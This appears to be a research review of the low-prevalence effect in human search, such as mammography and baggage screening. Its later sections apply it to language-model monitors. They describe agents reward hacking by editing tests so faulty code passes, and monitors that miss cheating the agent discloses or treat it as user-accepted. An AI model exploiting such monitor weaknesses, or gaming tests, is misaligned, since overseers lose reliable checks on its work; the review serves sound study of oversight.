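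Eye-tracking helps to separate targets that searchers never look at from targets that they look at but fail to report. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that many misses of rare targets are of the first kind. In radiology, more than a third of missed cancers lie in areas that the radiologist never looked at directly. *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015) found that people also fail to report some targets they look straight at. The same study used rapid streams of pictures, in which the experimenter sets the pace and viewers cannot end the search early. Viewers still missed rare targets more often than common ones.

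An eye-tracker records where people look, but it can't show what they perceive. Someone who looks at a rare target and answers "absent" may have failed to recognise it, or half-recognised it and wanted more evidence. Deciding whether an item is a target and deciding when to stop searching also affect each other, because a person in a hurry gathers less evidence from each item. *No stone unturned* cites findings that people spend less time examining each object when targets are rare. The mix of causes probably varies with the task. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects early quitting as the explanation for missed rare targets in dynamic displays.

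The evidence for a criterion shift is strong across tasks. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each comparing a base rate of 1% to 30% with one of around 50%. On average, the criterion was 1.80 standard deviations higher at the low base rate (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, and the confidence interval included zero. Larger differences in base rate were associated with larger criterion shifts. The type of picture, the searcher's expertise and the time limit made no significant difference, although the comparison for simple shapes had too little data to be reliable.

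The average shift may be an overestimate. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when journals favour striking results, though differences between the tasks could also explain it. Of roughly 140 qualifying comparisons, fewer than half had usable data. Most of the low base rates were between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%, so the analysis provides little evidence about how people behave when only one case in a thousand contains a target.

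### When people widen the category instead

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Levari and colleagues showed people dots whose colours ranged from mostly blue to mostly purple (*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, 2018). When blue dots became rare, people began to call some purple dots blue (recounted in *When experience does not promote expertise*). The researchers found a similar change when people judged whether faces looked threatening. They used the term "prevalence-induced concept change" for this widening of a category as its examples become scarce. People's criterion fell in these experiments, whereas it rises in the low-prevalence effect.

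Whether people miss more rare targets or raise more false alarms seems to depend heavily on feedback. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, asked people to find a letter T among Ls when a T was present in 80% or 20% of displays. The 106 people who received feedback after every display missed more targets at the lower rate and were quicker to decide that a target was absent. The 98 who received no feedback showed no reliable change on either measure, but they raised more false alarms at the lower rate. Cox suggests that feedback makes people confident that targets are rare, while people without feedback may take their long run of "absent" answers as a sign that they are missing something. Most studies of rare targets use base rates well below 20%, so the result may not apply to much rarer targets.

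Other tasks confirm that feedback matters but give less support for a full reversal. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), online volunteers judged images of skin lesions. They became more conservative when disease was rare, but only when they received feedback. Without it, their criterion moved slightly the other way, though not by a statistically reliable amount. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) compared novices with experts at telling cancerous blood cells from normal ones. Both groups became more conservative with feedback, and neither shifted significantly without it. Across the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, feedback after every trial was associated with a criterion shift about 0.97 standard deviations larger. A summary at the end of each block had no reliable effect, but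 only one publication had tested it.

The reversal may need a category with no sharp boundary. Blue shades gradually into purple, so people can shift where they divide the two. A T is either on the screen or not, so Cox's extra false alarms are harder to explain by a shifting boundary. They fit better with people doubting their ability to spot the target.

Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers received no feedback and still missed three times as many targets at the lowest base rate. They could learn the base rate without feedback because a message on the screen told them before every 200 displays whether targets would be common or rare. Most likely, people respond to how common they believe targets are, and feedback is one of several ways they form that belief. An experiment by Schwark and colleagues (2012), as described by Caruso and colleagues, supports this interpretation. People who were falsely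 told they had missed targets then detected more of the real ones, although the base rate had not changed.

Laboratory experiments often give people feedback after every decision, which is almost impossible at work. *When experience does not promote expertise* points out that if someone already knew the right answers, nobody would need a human screener. Caruso and colleagues therefore warn that experiments with constant feedback may overstate the low-prevalence effect in real jobs.

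### Rarity and time on task

Researchers use the word "vigilance" both for watching for rare events and for staying alert over a long period, which makes two effects easy to confuse. The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The vigilance decrement is a decline in detection over the course of a watch, and it can occur even when the base rate stays constant. We can learn little from evidence about human fatigue about a language model that starts afresh with each transcript, because it doesn't keep watch over a long period.

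Experiments on people can confuse the effect of rarity with the effect of tiredness, because collecting enough rare targets takes a long session. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers searched five times as many displays at the 2% base rate as at either of the other two rates. The experimenters offered a break after every 200 displays and reversed the order of the blocks for half of the volunteers. The order made no systematic difference, which suggests that tiredness was not the main cause of the extra misses.

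Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) varied the base rate of targets and followed performance over time. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes their experiment. A row of six discs appeared every two seconds, and people had to report when one disc was slightly larger than the rest. The base rate ranged from 2% to 36% of rows. When targets were rarer, people made fewer hits and fewer false alarms, so their criterion was higher, meaning they were less willing to report a target. The criterion also rose slightly over the session, especially at lower base rates, but rarity had the larger effect. Sensitivity did not change over time.

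Another way to separate them is to mix a common target and a rare one in the same task. Tiredness and a habit of answering "absent" or quitting early should then affect both targets equally. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* used this design, and people missed the rarer target more often and were slower when they did find it. The low-prevalence effect also occurs when the task isn't divided into separate displays. In *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes* (Paavola and Moore, 2025), people continuously watched a group of flickering discs for ones that stayed faint too long. They did worse when the probability of such an event was 25% than when it was 75%.

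Part of the vigilance decrement may come from people learning how rare the target is. *The vigilance decrement* cites an analysis of 30 studies by Craig (1978), who argued that people start a watch by overestimating how often signals will occur, then report fewer and fewer until the number of reports roughly matches the number of signals. But learning the base rate cannot be the whole explanation, because Mackworth's watchers recovered after a break and improved after a telephone call, and neither would have made them forget how rare the skips were.

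Researchers still disagree about whether people also become less sensitive during a watch. See and colleagues (1995) compared 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity usually fell, with an average effect size of 0.73. Thomson and colleagues (2016) replied that many of these tasks produce almost no false alarms from the start. If false alarms cannot fall further, a stricter criterion lowers only the hits, and the formula wrongly shows a loss of sensitivity. They asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals and added words for other animals as lures to produce more false alarms. When they compared responses to the targets with responses to the lures, sensitivity no longer fell over time, but the criterion still became stricter. Critics answered that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the earlier evidence.

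Some of the apparent loss may also come from moments when people stop paying attention. Suppose a watcher has a 90% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate while attentive, but is inattentive a fifth of the time and reports nothing then. The overall hit rate falls to 72% and the false alarm rate to 4%. As a result, d′ drops from 2.93 to 2.33 and c rises from 0.18 to 0.58, although the watcher's judgement while attentive hasn't changed. When Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022) allowed for such lapses in a reanalysis of a large set of vigilance data, they found evidence that people were lapsing more often, rather than evidence that their sensitivity was declining.

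## Studies of professional screeners and of ways to reduce their misses

Professionals also seem to miss more targets when targets are rare, though their training might be expected to protect them from this low-prevalence effect. Radiologists, for example, spend years learning what a tumour looks like and know what a miss can do to a patient. The evidence comes from a few studies that only approximate a test at work, because researchers can't make cancer more common among a clinic's patients to see whether detection improves. These studies also suggest that some ways of reducing misses add false alarms.

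### Known cancers among routine mammograms

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to the routine work of a hospital's breast-screening service. Half contained a cancer, and the other half came from women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two more years. Radiologists had already missed some of the cancers once, on scans taken a year or two before the diagnosis.

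The researchers gave the cases fictitious names and spread them thinly enough over nine months that the base rate rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Fourteen radiologists read them as part of their normal work, with one radiologist reading each case, and none reported that a planted case seemed out of place. Nine months after that phase ended, six of them each read all 100 cases in a laboratory in about three hours, at a base rate of 50%. The last two columns below give d′ and c, calculated from the error rates.

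| Setting | Base rate | Miss rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | about 1% | 30% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |

In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. All six laboratory readers found seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so it was possible to see all 15.

The criterion rose when cancers were rare, as it did in the experiments on volunteers, but the calculated sensitivity also fell. If only the criterion had changed, a miss rate of 30% would have come with a false alarm rate of about 10%, but the observed rate was 20%. The drop in sensitivity could be due to chance, since the clinic rate is based on only ten false alarms. The fall in the false alarm rate from 27% to 20% was not statistically reliable either.

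The two settings also differed in more than the base rate. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less motivated, which would have made the measured effect smaller. But the radiologists may also have had fewer distractions during three hours set aside for one group of images than on an ordinary working day. Changing only the base rate was impractical, because radiologists would notice at once if a tenth of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory study at a base rate of 1% would need thousands of normal mammograms.

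Compared with an ideal observer, the radiologists used a lenient threshold in the clinic. Their criterion there, 0.16, is optimal at the usual base rate of 0.3% if missing a cancer is about 270 times as bad as a false alarm. Their laboratory criterion implied a ratio of less than 2, and an ideal observer who kept that ratio in the clinic would have reported almost nothing. The radiologists adjusted to rarity much less than an ideal observer would, yet they still missed more than twice as many cancers in the clinic as in the laboratory.

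In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe warned that the cases the team had chosen for the study did not measure the hospital's overall performance. He suggested that rarity might account for about half of the cancers that screening misses. That estimate may be too high, because it treats prevalence as the only important difference between the clinic and the laboratory.

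### Radiologists who seemed unaffected

A 2003 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues seems to have reached the opposite conclusion. According to Evans and colleagues, it found that prevalence did not change the area under the curve.

That measure covers every possible threshold, however, so it cannot show a move from one threshold to another. Gur's group reanalysed the data in 2008 and found that the readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits a shift in criterion. Their results are therefore evidence against a loss of sensitivity, but not against a rise in misses. The results also give some reason to suspect that the lower d′ in the mammography study came from working conditions or chance.

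In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues tested whether radiologists' performance changed with how common they expected abnormalities to be. Twenty-two experienced radiologists, in three groups, examined the same 30 chest X-rays, 15 of which were abnormal. According to Health Imaging's *Radiology*, the researchers found no evidence that expectation affected the experts' skill at interpretation.

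Expectation did change how long radiologists looked. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* reanalysed two experiments of this design, in which researchers told radiologists that 9, 15 or 22 of the 30 images were abnormal. On the normal images, radiologists who expected the fewest abnormalities spent an average of 8 to 10 seconds, and those who expected the most spent 17 to 18. The shorter searches were not measurably less accurate. However, even the lowest expectation was 30%, a hundred times the rate of cancer in breast screening. Radiologists with good reason to expect almost no abnormalities might search for much less time.

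Other studies of doctors do find shifts in what they report. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall*, 33 radiologists searched 47 chest X-rays for signs of cancer, and they reported too much disease when clinical histories led them to expect more of it. *Hip fracture or not?* compared specialists, such as radiologists and orthopaedic doctors, with paediatricians, dentists and other doctors who rarely judge hip X-rays. When fractures were rare, the non-specialists became more willing to report one. The specialists became more reluctant, which is the usual low-prevalence effect, so expertise did not protect against it in that study.

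### Airport officers and a smartphone game

Wolfe and colleagues (2013) had newly trained airport checkpoint officers search X-ray images of five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs, as described in Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Threats were common in the fourth set and rare in the other four. The officers detected threats better when threats were common, so the effect appeared in professional screeners. These officers had little experience, though, and they were searching test images with no passengers waiting. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, security professionals also failed to detect fake identity documents when fakes were rare.

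Real threats are much rarer than the targets in any of these tests. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) examined detection at such low rates, using millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden items in bags. The rarest items had what the researchers called "catastrophically low detection rates". Detection fell by roughly the same number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in an item's frequency, and this logarithmic relationship accounted for 92% of the variation in detection.

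These data would have been very hard to collect in a laboratory, because a volunteer would have to search 2,000 bags, on average, to get one chance of missing an item that appears in one bag in 2,000. Some kinds of target are also much rarer than the category they belong to. Cancer appears in about 0.5% of mammograms, but architectural distortion, one sign of it, appears in fewer than 0.05%. A screener who is used to finding cancer may therefore have very little practice with that sign.

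The game is weaker evidence about why players missed the rare items. Rare and common items were different objects, so some of the rare ones may have been harder to recognise however often they appeared. But difficulty alone could explain such a tight relationship only if it closely tracked frequency. Players also had fewer chances to learn what the rare items looked like, so they may have missed some because they didn't know them well enough, rather than because they didn't expect to find them.

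The game shows how steeply detection can fall as items become rarer, but its miss rates are not estimates for a real checkpoint, partly because its players are not officers. Security Magazine reported an experiment in which students and US airport officers searched for simple shapes. The students took 3.86 seconds per display and were 82% accurate, while the officers took more than 6 seconds and were 87% to 88% accurate. Officers who search more slowly and thoroughly might miss fewer very rare items than players do.

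### Bursts of common targets

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises a 2007 study in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing volunteers' misses, including having two people work on the same search and mixing common targets in with the rare ones. The only method that raised detection of rare targets was to insert short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people received feedback between long stretches of rare targets without feedback. The bursts also raised false alarms.

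According to Caruso and colleagues, these bursts made people's criterion for reporting a target more lenient, and it stayed that way when targets became rare again. The newly trained airport officers showed the same carry-over. Threats were rare in the first three sets of bags and in the final set, but officers did better on the final set, which came after one with many threats. Because the set with many threats always came fourth, practice may explain part of that improvement.

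*How one block of trials influences the next* examined the carry-over in more detail, using 2,080 pairs of consecutive blocks in which online volunteers judged 80 skin lesions each. Half of the images showed cancer in some blocks and a fifth did in others. When volunteers received feedback, a block with many cancers made them readier to report cancer in the next block, and a block with few made them less ready. Blocks without feedback had almost no influence on the next one. The effect was as large in the second half of the next block as in the first, and a longer delay between blocks did not reliably weaken it. Volunteers' ability to tell cancers from other lesions hardly changed, so a burst of targets mainly affects how readily people report them.

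A clinic that considers a missed cancer far worse than an unnecessary second examination could reasonably accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers. Wolfe proposed in Scientific American that radiologists might start with a warm-up set containing many cancers, but he had not yet tested this on them.

Explaining the problem to people seems to reduce misses much less. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed drivers video clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard. The drivers were more than twice as likely to miss a hazard when 4% of the clips contained one as when 50% did. In another experiment, the researchers told people about this effect beforehand, and it persisted.

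Misleading people has a stronger effect. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025), participants who were falsely told they had missed cancers went on to miss fewer real ones but, as usual, raised more false alarms. When the false reports covered both misses and false alarms, false alarms rose and misses did not fall. Signing a pledge reduced the low-prevalence effect in a search for letters but not in a search for cancers on mammograms, which is a reason not to rely on remedies that have worked only with simple displays.

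### Artificial threats in real baggage

Many airports permanently raise the number of targets with a system called threat image projection, which inserts a recorded X-ray image of a gun, bomb or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. If the officer presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was artificial. If it was, the officer checks the image of the bag again without the inserted threat. If it was not, staff inspect the bag itself.

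*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed four years of records from a European airport, covering 1,199,838 artificial threats and 728 officers. The threat image projection system inserted artificial threats into 2.9% of bags. That rate is far higher than the rate of real bombs and guns, but still low enough that volunteers in laboratories miss many targets.

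The researchers compared these records with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real forbidden items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Officers caught 79% of those items. An officer whose hit rate on artificial threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of catching a real item. The artificial threats were easier to catch on average, though. Officers' hit rate on them rose to about 90% over the four years, perhaps partly because the officers came to recognise the images. In earlier research at an international airport, officers judged about a third of such images unrealistic.

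Covert tests vary widely in difficulty, so the 79% does not apply to airports in general. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners.

These records show that artificial threats can be used to measure skill, but not that they reduce misses. Showing that would require comparing these officers with similar ones who never see artificial threats. The records also can't be used to separate sensitivity from criterion, because the system did not record usable false alarms. Officers stop many bags for ordinary reasons, such as a bottle that is too large, and the system counted those stops together with mistaken reports of threats. The method can also cause misses. If officers meet threats only as inserted images, they may wrongly assume that a suspicious bag is safe once the system reports that it contained no artificial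 threat. Buser and colleagues recommend frequent covert tests partly for this reason.

Experiments have had mixed results on whether inserting artificial targets helps. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people examine each image.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) did find that people missed fewer rare targets when displays with known targets, followed by feedback, were scattered through the search. The rare target was a letter T among Ls. When people had to look for both T and O, misses fell more for the letter that appeared more often in the added displays. Eye-tracking showed that the added targets drew people's attention towards similar shapes. People did not inspect more items, and their criterion for reporting a target did not change.

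Becker and colleagues concluded from a further experiment that the added targets helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone could not explain the benefit. Guiding attention better is more useful than setting a more lenient threshold for reporting a target, because it need not add false alarms, but here it helped only with targets that closely matched the added ones. Adding artificial guns at a checkpoint might therefore do little to help screeners detect an unfamiliar bomb.

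### Asking for the closest match

*Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* tested another remedy, which was to ask people to pick out the item most similar to the target on every display, whether or not the target was there, instead of reporting whether it was present. Across three experiments with 41, 40 and 44 adults, people given the ordinary instructions showed strong low-prevalence effects. The researchers detected no such effect with the new instruction, which required no training, even though the displays were the same. With groups of this size, they could have missed a small effect.

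The instruction to name the closest match probably helps because people can no longer answer "absent" after a quick look. They have to compare the items first, even after many displays without a target. If this makes them inspect more of each display, the extra evidence should improve their sensitivity.

Someone still has to decide whether the closest match is suspicious enough to raise an alarm. The most gun-like object in a harmless suitcase might be a hairdryer, and because every bag has a closest match, an officer who checked each one would have to open every bag. Rarity could again raise the criterion for this decision, and lowering it would again add false alarms.

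## Experiments that change how common the target is for a language model

A language model that sees each item in a fresh context cannot detect that targets are rare unless the experimenter states the base rate in the prompt or includes other items, most of them without the target. Few experiments do either, and most of these involve ordinary judgements, such as whether a paper is relevant or a comment is harmful, rather than detecting misbehaviour by AI agents.

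*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) recalculates detectors' results for base rates of 1% to 10%, assuming that a detector's scores stay the same however common attacks are. That assumption needs testing for a monitor that knows the base rate or reads cases in batches, so recalculation is no substitute for an experiment that changes the base rate.

### Telling the model the base rate

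*Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) tested both methods on a task in which targets are usually rare. Researchers writing a systematic literature review read hundreds or thousands of titles and abstracts to find the few papers that meet their criteria. The experiment used 6,642 papers from five finished software engineering reviews, in which 2.9%, 3.5%, 10.5%, 17.4% and 53.0% of the papers were relevant. Between March and May 2026, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini marked each paper "include" or "exclude". They judged the papers one at a time or in batches of 20, and the prompt either stated the review's true share of relevant papers or left it out.

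Adding a sentence that stated the share had little effect. When Llama judged papers one at a time, the sentence changed 0.9% to 2.3% of its decisions, depending on the review. When Llama judged them in batches, it changed none of the 6,642 decisions. For GPT-5-mini, it changed 0.5% to 6.3% of decisions on single papers and 0.9% to 9.3% in batches. The changes had no consistent direction.

These results don't show that the models neglect base rates, because an ideal observer that had already assumed roughly the right share would also have ignored the sentence stating it. Hida and colleagues compared prompts that gave the true share with prompts that gave none. A stricter test would state a share of 3% and then a share of 50% for the same papers. The two models also differed from each other far more than the sentence changed either of them. In the review where 10.5% of papers were relevant,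 Llama missed 7.5% of the relevant papers when it judged papers one at a time, and GPT-5-mini missed 63%.

Laubrock did state different shares for the same items. In his experiment on whether a person or an AI had written a German text, the prompt stated that AI had written 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study. The base-rate term in the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), is ln 4 at 80% and −ln 4 at 20%. The ideal shift between the two prompts is the difference:

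ln 4 − (−ln 4) = ln 16 = 2.77

The unit is the nat, which is like a bit but uses the natural logarithm. A shift of 2.77 nats multiplies by 16 the odds that an AI wrote a text. An ideal observer would make the same shift for every text, however human it looked.

Laubrock calculated each model's log-odds from the probabilities it gave the two possible answers. He tested six open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters: Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Apertus 1.5 and two sizes of Gemma 3. For each, he compared the base model with a version further trained as an assistant.

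| | Average shift from 20% to 80%, in nats | Share of the ideal shift |
|---|---|---|
| Six base models | 0.18 to 1.40 | 6% to 51% |
| Five of the six assistants | 3.67 to 10.93 | 130% to 390% |
| OLMo 3 Think, the sixth assistant | 1.21 | 44% |

The least responsive base model multiplied the odds by only 1.2, and the most responsive assistant multiplied them by about 56,000.

The size of the shift depended partly on wording. When the sentence gave the human share first, the assistant version of Gemma 3 4B shifted by 5.61 nats instead of 10.65. The assistants also gave more extreme log-odds in general, so their large shifts do not necessarily mean they gave base rates too much weight compared with the texts. Laubrock therefore compared each shift with how much the model's log-odds varied among texts of the same kind. On this measure, the shifts were 0.9 to 3.3 standard deviations for the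 base models and 2.0 to 5.3 for the assistants, so the two ranges overlap.

The stated share of AI-written texts mainly affected the models' criterion, or how readily they answered "AI", as rarity does in people. Raising the share from 20% to 80% made the models readier to answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, a model gave nearly every text the same answer under both prompts. Sensitivity, the ability to tell AI-written texts from human ones, changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. A monitor told in its prompt that misbehaviour is rare may therefore flag less often while remaining about as able to recognise misbehaviour. But these small models were poor judges of authorship, and most monitors face a base rate much lower than 20%.

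The two experiments seem to conflict partly because they measured different things. Laubrock recorded every change in the log-odds, while Hida and colleagues counted only changed decisions. A change in the log-odds alters a decision only if the item was near the threshold. In a third of Laubrock's comparisons, even a fourfold increase in the stated share changed almost no answers.

### Rare targets in a batch

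Batching changed many more decisions than stating the share did. When Llama judged papers in batches of 20 instead of one at a time, it changed 5.6% to 26.7% of its decisions. GPT-5-mini changed 1.3% to 14.0%. The last two columns of the table show the percentage-point change in the share of papers each model included.

| Relevant papers in the review | Average number per batch | Change for Llama | Change for GPT-5-mini |
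|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | 0.6 | +7.8 | −0.7 |
| 3.5% | 0.7 | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| 10.5% | 2.1 | +3.5 | −0.3 |
| 17.4% | 3.5 | +10.5 | +6.0 |
| 53.0% | 10.6 | −25.3 | −11.0 |

Batching made Llama include more papers where relevant ones were rare and far fewer where they were common. In most search experiments, people instead report targets less often when they are rare. Llama's behaviour looks more like prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen a category as its examples become scarce. GPT-5-mini hardly changed in the three reviews with the fewest relevant papers but, like Llama, became stricter in the review where they were most common.

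In the review where 3.5% of papers were relevant, Llama included 101 papers that it had previously excluded, 29 of them relevant. It also excluded 13 that it had previously included, and the published counts imply that all 13 were relevant. Overall, it correctly included 16 more of the 71 relevant papers and wrongly included 72 more of the 1,977 irrelevant ones.

Llama was responding to the content of the papers when it included more of them. Random changes to its decisions could also raise the number of inclusions, because a model that rejects nearly everything has many more rejections to reverse, but 101 papers drawn at random from this review would contain only three or four relevant ones. A lower threshold could explain the new inclusions but not the 13 relevant papers that Llama dropped, so batching must have changed more than the threshold.

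In the review where 53% of papers were relevant, both models missed more relevant papers when they judged in batches. Llama changed 80 of its 300 decisions, and 78 of those changes were from "include" to "exclude". Hida and colleagues suggest that a model may drift towards including a moderate share of each batch. A monitor that did this would raise more false alarms in clean batches and miss more misbehaviour in batches full of it.

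The evidence for such a habit is weak. Within each review, the researchers compared single and batched judgements of the same papers, which is a fair test of batching. But the reviews differed in topic, criteria and difficulty as well as in the share of relevant papers, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of rarity. Only one review had a high share, and the researchers ran each condition once, with one arrangement of the batches. The experiment therefore shows that batching changes decisions, but only suggests that the direction of the change depends on how rare relevant papers are.

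### Cheating among harmless coding transcripts

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) studies a task closer to an AI monitor's work. Its benchmark, TRACE, contains 517 synthetic transcripts of coding sessions. In 268 of them, the agent cheats, for example by editing a test so that faulty code passes. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the transcripts, and three software engineers checked them.

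The researchers gave monitors clusters of 1, 5 or 10 transcripts and set the share of harmless transcripts at 25%, 50% or 90%. At 90%, a cluster of ten contains one case of cheating. The six monitors were leading models in January 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Monitors did better when they could compare transcripts. GPT-5.2, the best of them, had a "Detection Rate" of 45% on single transcripts and 63% in clusters. All six monitors also became better at naming the kind of cheating as the share of harmless transcripts rose from 25% to 90%. Deshpande and colleagues suggest that more harmless examples help a model to tell cheating from ordinary work. This would fit the idea that a familiar kind of misbehaviour is easier to notice among many routine cases, but neither score measures how much cheating the monitors missed.

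Despite its name, the Detection Rate is not a hit rate. It is a macro F1 score, which combines several kinds of error. For one category, F1 is:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 score for cheating and the F1 score for harmless transcripts, where correctly passing a harmless transcript counts as a hit. On TRACE's mix of transcripts, tossing a coin would score about 50%. A monitor that caught one in eight cases of cheating and raised no false alarms would score 45%, the same as GPT-5.2 on single transcripts.

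The score also depends on the mix of transcripts. The next table shows this for two invented monitors whose error rates never change.

| Harmless share | Macro F1 with 20% misses and 5% false alarms | Macro F1 with 87.5% misses and no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 81% | 33% |
| 50% | 87% | 46% |
| 90% | 84% | 59% |

The second monitor's score nearly doubles as cheating becomes rarer, although it misses the same share of cheating throughout. Claude Opus 4.5 was this kind of monitor on single transcripts. Everything it flagged was cheating, but it missed most cases. Making cheating rarer can by itself raise such a monitor's score considerably.

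The result for different shares of harmless transcripts uses another measure, the Match Rate, which is an F1 score for naming the right kind of cheating and covers only the cases that the monitor detected. Suppose a monitor detects eight of ten cases and names five of the eight correctly. If it then detects only the four most obvious cases and names them all correctly, its Match Rate rises even though it misses six cases instead of two. (The paper is inconsistent about GPT-5.2's Match Rate on single transcripts, giving 61% in one place and a range of 35% to 41% for all models in another.) TRACE is therefore evidence that comparison helps monitors identify cheating, but it does not show whether they miss less cheating when it is rarer.

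Deshpande and colleagues also read 34 transcripts per model to see why monitors went wrong. If the user in the transcript missed the cheating and accepted the work, the monitor often passed it too, with explanations such as "the user explicitly accepted this". Monitors also tended to pass cheating that the agent had openly described. They dismissed some cheating as poor engineering, even with a more specific prompt. These errors resemble the cases Anthropic found where its own monitor wrongly assumed consent, and they could occur at any base rate.

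### How much the rest of the batch matters

Changing the mix of a batch also changes which items the model reads and in what order. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, measured how much these details affect verdicts. Five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged 2,000 social-media comments for harm, 2,000 short answers to science questions for correctness, and 2,000 reviews for their star rating. The researchers randomly divided the same items into batches of 25, then divided them again differently.

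The second division changed 11% to 22% of the decisions about harm and correctness. Trivial edits, such as renaming the items or rewording the instruction, changed at most 4% to 8%, depending on the model and the task. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions between divisions. Star ratings were much easier to judge, and only 3% to 4% of the decisions about them changed.

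Overall accuracy would hardly reveal this. For the five smaller models, the area under the curve differed by at most 0.033 between batched and single judgements, because some verdicts improved while others got worse. A benchmark that gives each monitor one overall score could also fail to show that a transcript's verdict depends on its batch.

Xie and Alanwar then separated the effects of the order of the other items, the target's position, and which items shared the batch. They changed some of these while keeping the rest fixed. Order and position accounted for most of the variation. In a further experiment, in which the model judged each batch in nine orders, the choice of items accounted for 11% to 22% of the variation. Even after a majority vote over the nine orders, more than half of the changes remained.

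Rarity can act only through which items share the batch, and random batches hardly vary in how many targets they contain. If half of the comments are harmful, a comment has an average of 12 harmful neighbours among its 24, and in about two thirds of batches the number is between 10 and 14. We can therefore learn little from this result about how much rarity matters, such as what would happen if the number fell from 12 to 1. The experiment does show how much order and position could distort a comparison between rare and common targets unless the experimenter controls for them.

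Batching also changed how readily some models flagged comments. Gemma 4 flagged 49% of the comments when it judged them singly and 31% in batches, and Granite 3.3 fell from 59% to 43%. In three of the four larger models, the share flagged was 9 to 17 percentage points lower in batches. Qwen3-4B and GLM-4 hardly changed. These falls resemble Llama's stricter decisions in the review with 53% relevant papers, since the models flagged around half of the comments when judging them singly. That makes Llama's result less likely to be an accident of one review, but it doesn't show what happens when targets are rare. Small batches didn't help much, as 9% to 16% of decisions still differed from single judgements with five items per prompt.

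Finally, Xie and Alanwar stopped the models just before they gave a verdict on a chosen item and edited the preceding text. Replacing the model's earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed the verdict on that item in 7% to 23% of cases, and replacing the texts of the other items changed it in 9% to 26%. Both the content of the other items and the model's earlier verdicts on them therefore influence its decisions.

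### Earlier verdicts and earlier facts

In a stream of mostly harmless transcripts, earlier "harmless" verdicts might make a monitor more likely to give that verdict again, but the innocent transcripts themselves might make a doubtful one look worse by comparison. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found both effects in decisions about refunds and similar claims (*Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*).

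A model read a policy, three past cases and a new request, then approved or refused the request. For each request, the researchers wrote two sets of past cases, one that deserved approval under the policy and one that deserved refusal. They also varied the outcomes recorded after the cases, so a case that deserved refusal might be followed by "APPROVE" or by no outcome. The 65 requests fell under nine policies paraphrased from real ones, such as the refund rules of the games shop Steam. All the requests were close calls for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the main model in the study. The table shows how often it approved them.

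| Recorded outcome of the past cases | Past cases deserved approval | Past cases deserved refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44% | 74% |
| None shown | 33% | 59% |
| Refused | 6% | 29% |

Changing the recorded outcomes of earlier cases from refusal to approval raised DeepSeek's approval rate by an average of 42 percentage points. The facts of those cases had the opposite effect: when no outcomes were shown, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26 points lower after cases that deserved approval than after cases that deserved refusal. GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same two effects, at 33 and 21 points.

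One possible reason is that a doubtful request looks weaker beside three sound ones. If a customer has played a game for three hours and the policy guarantees refunds only under two, the extra hour stands out more after three cases that met the limit. The effect was about as large for requests that human judges would have approved (25 points) as for those they would have refused (23 points). So even if the contrast helped the model notice real defects, it also pushed the model away from correct decisions.

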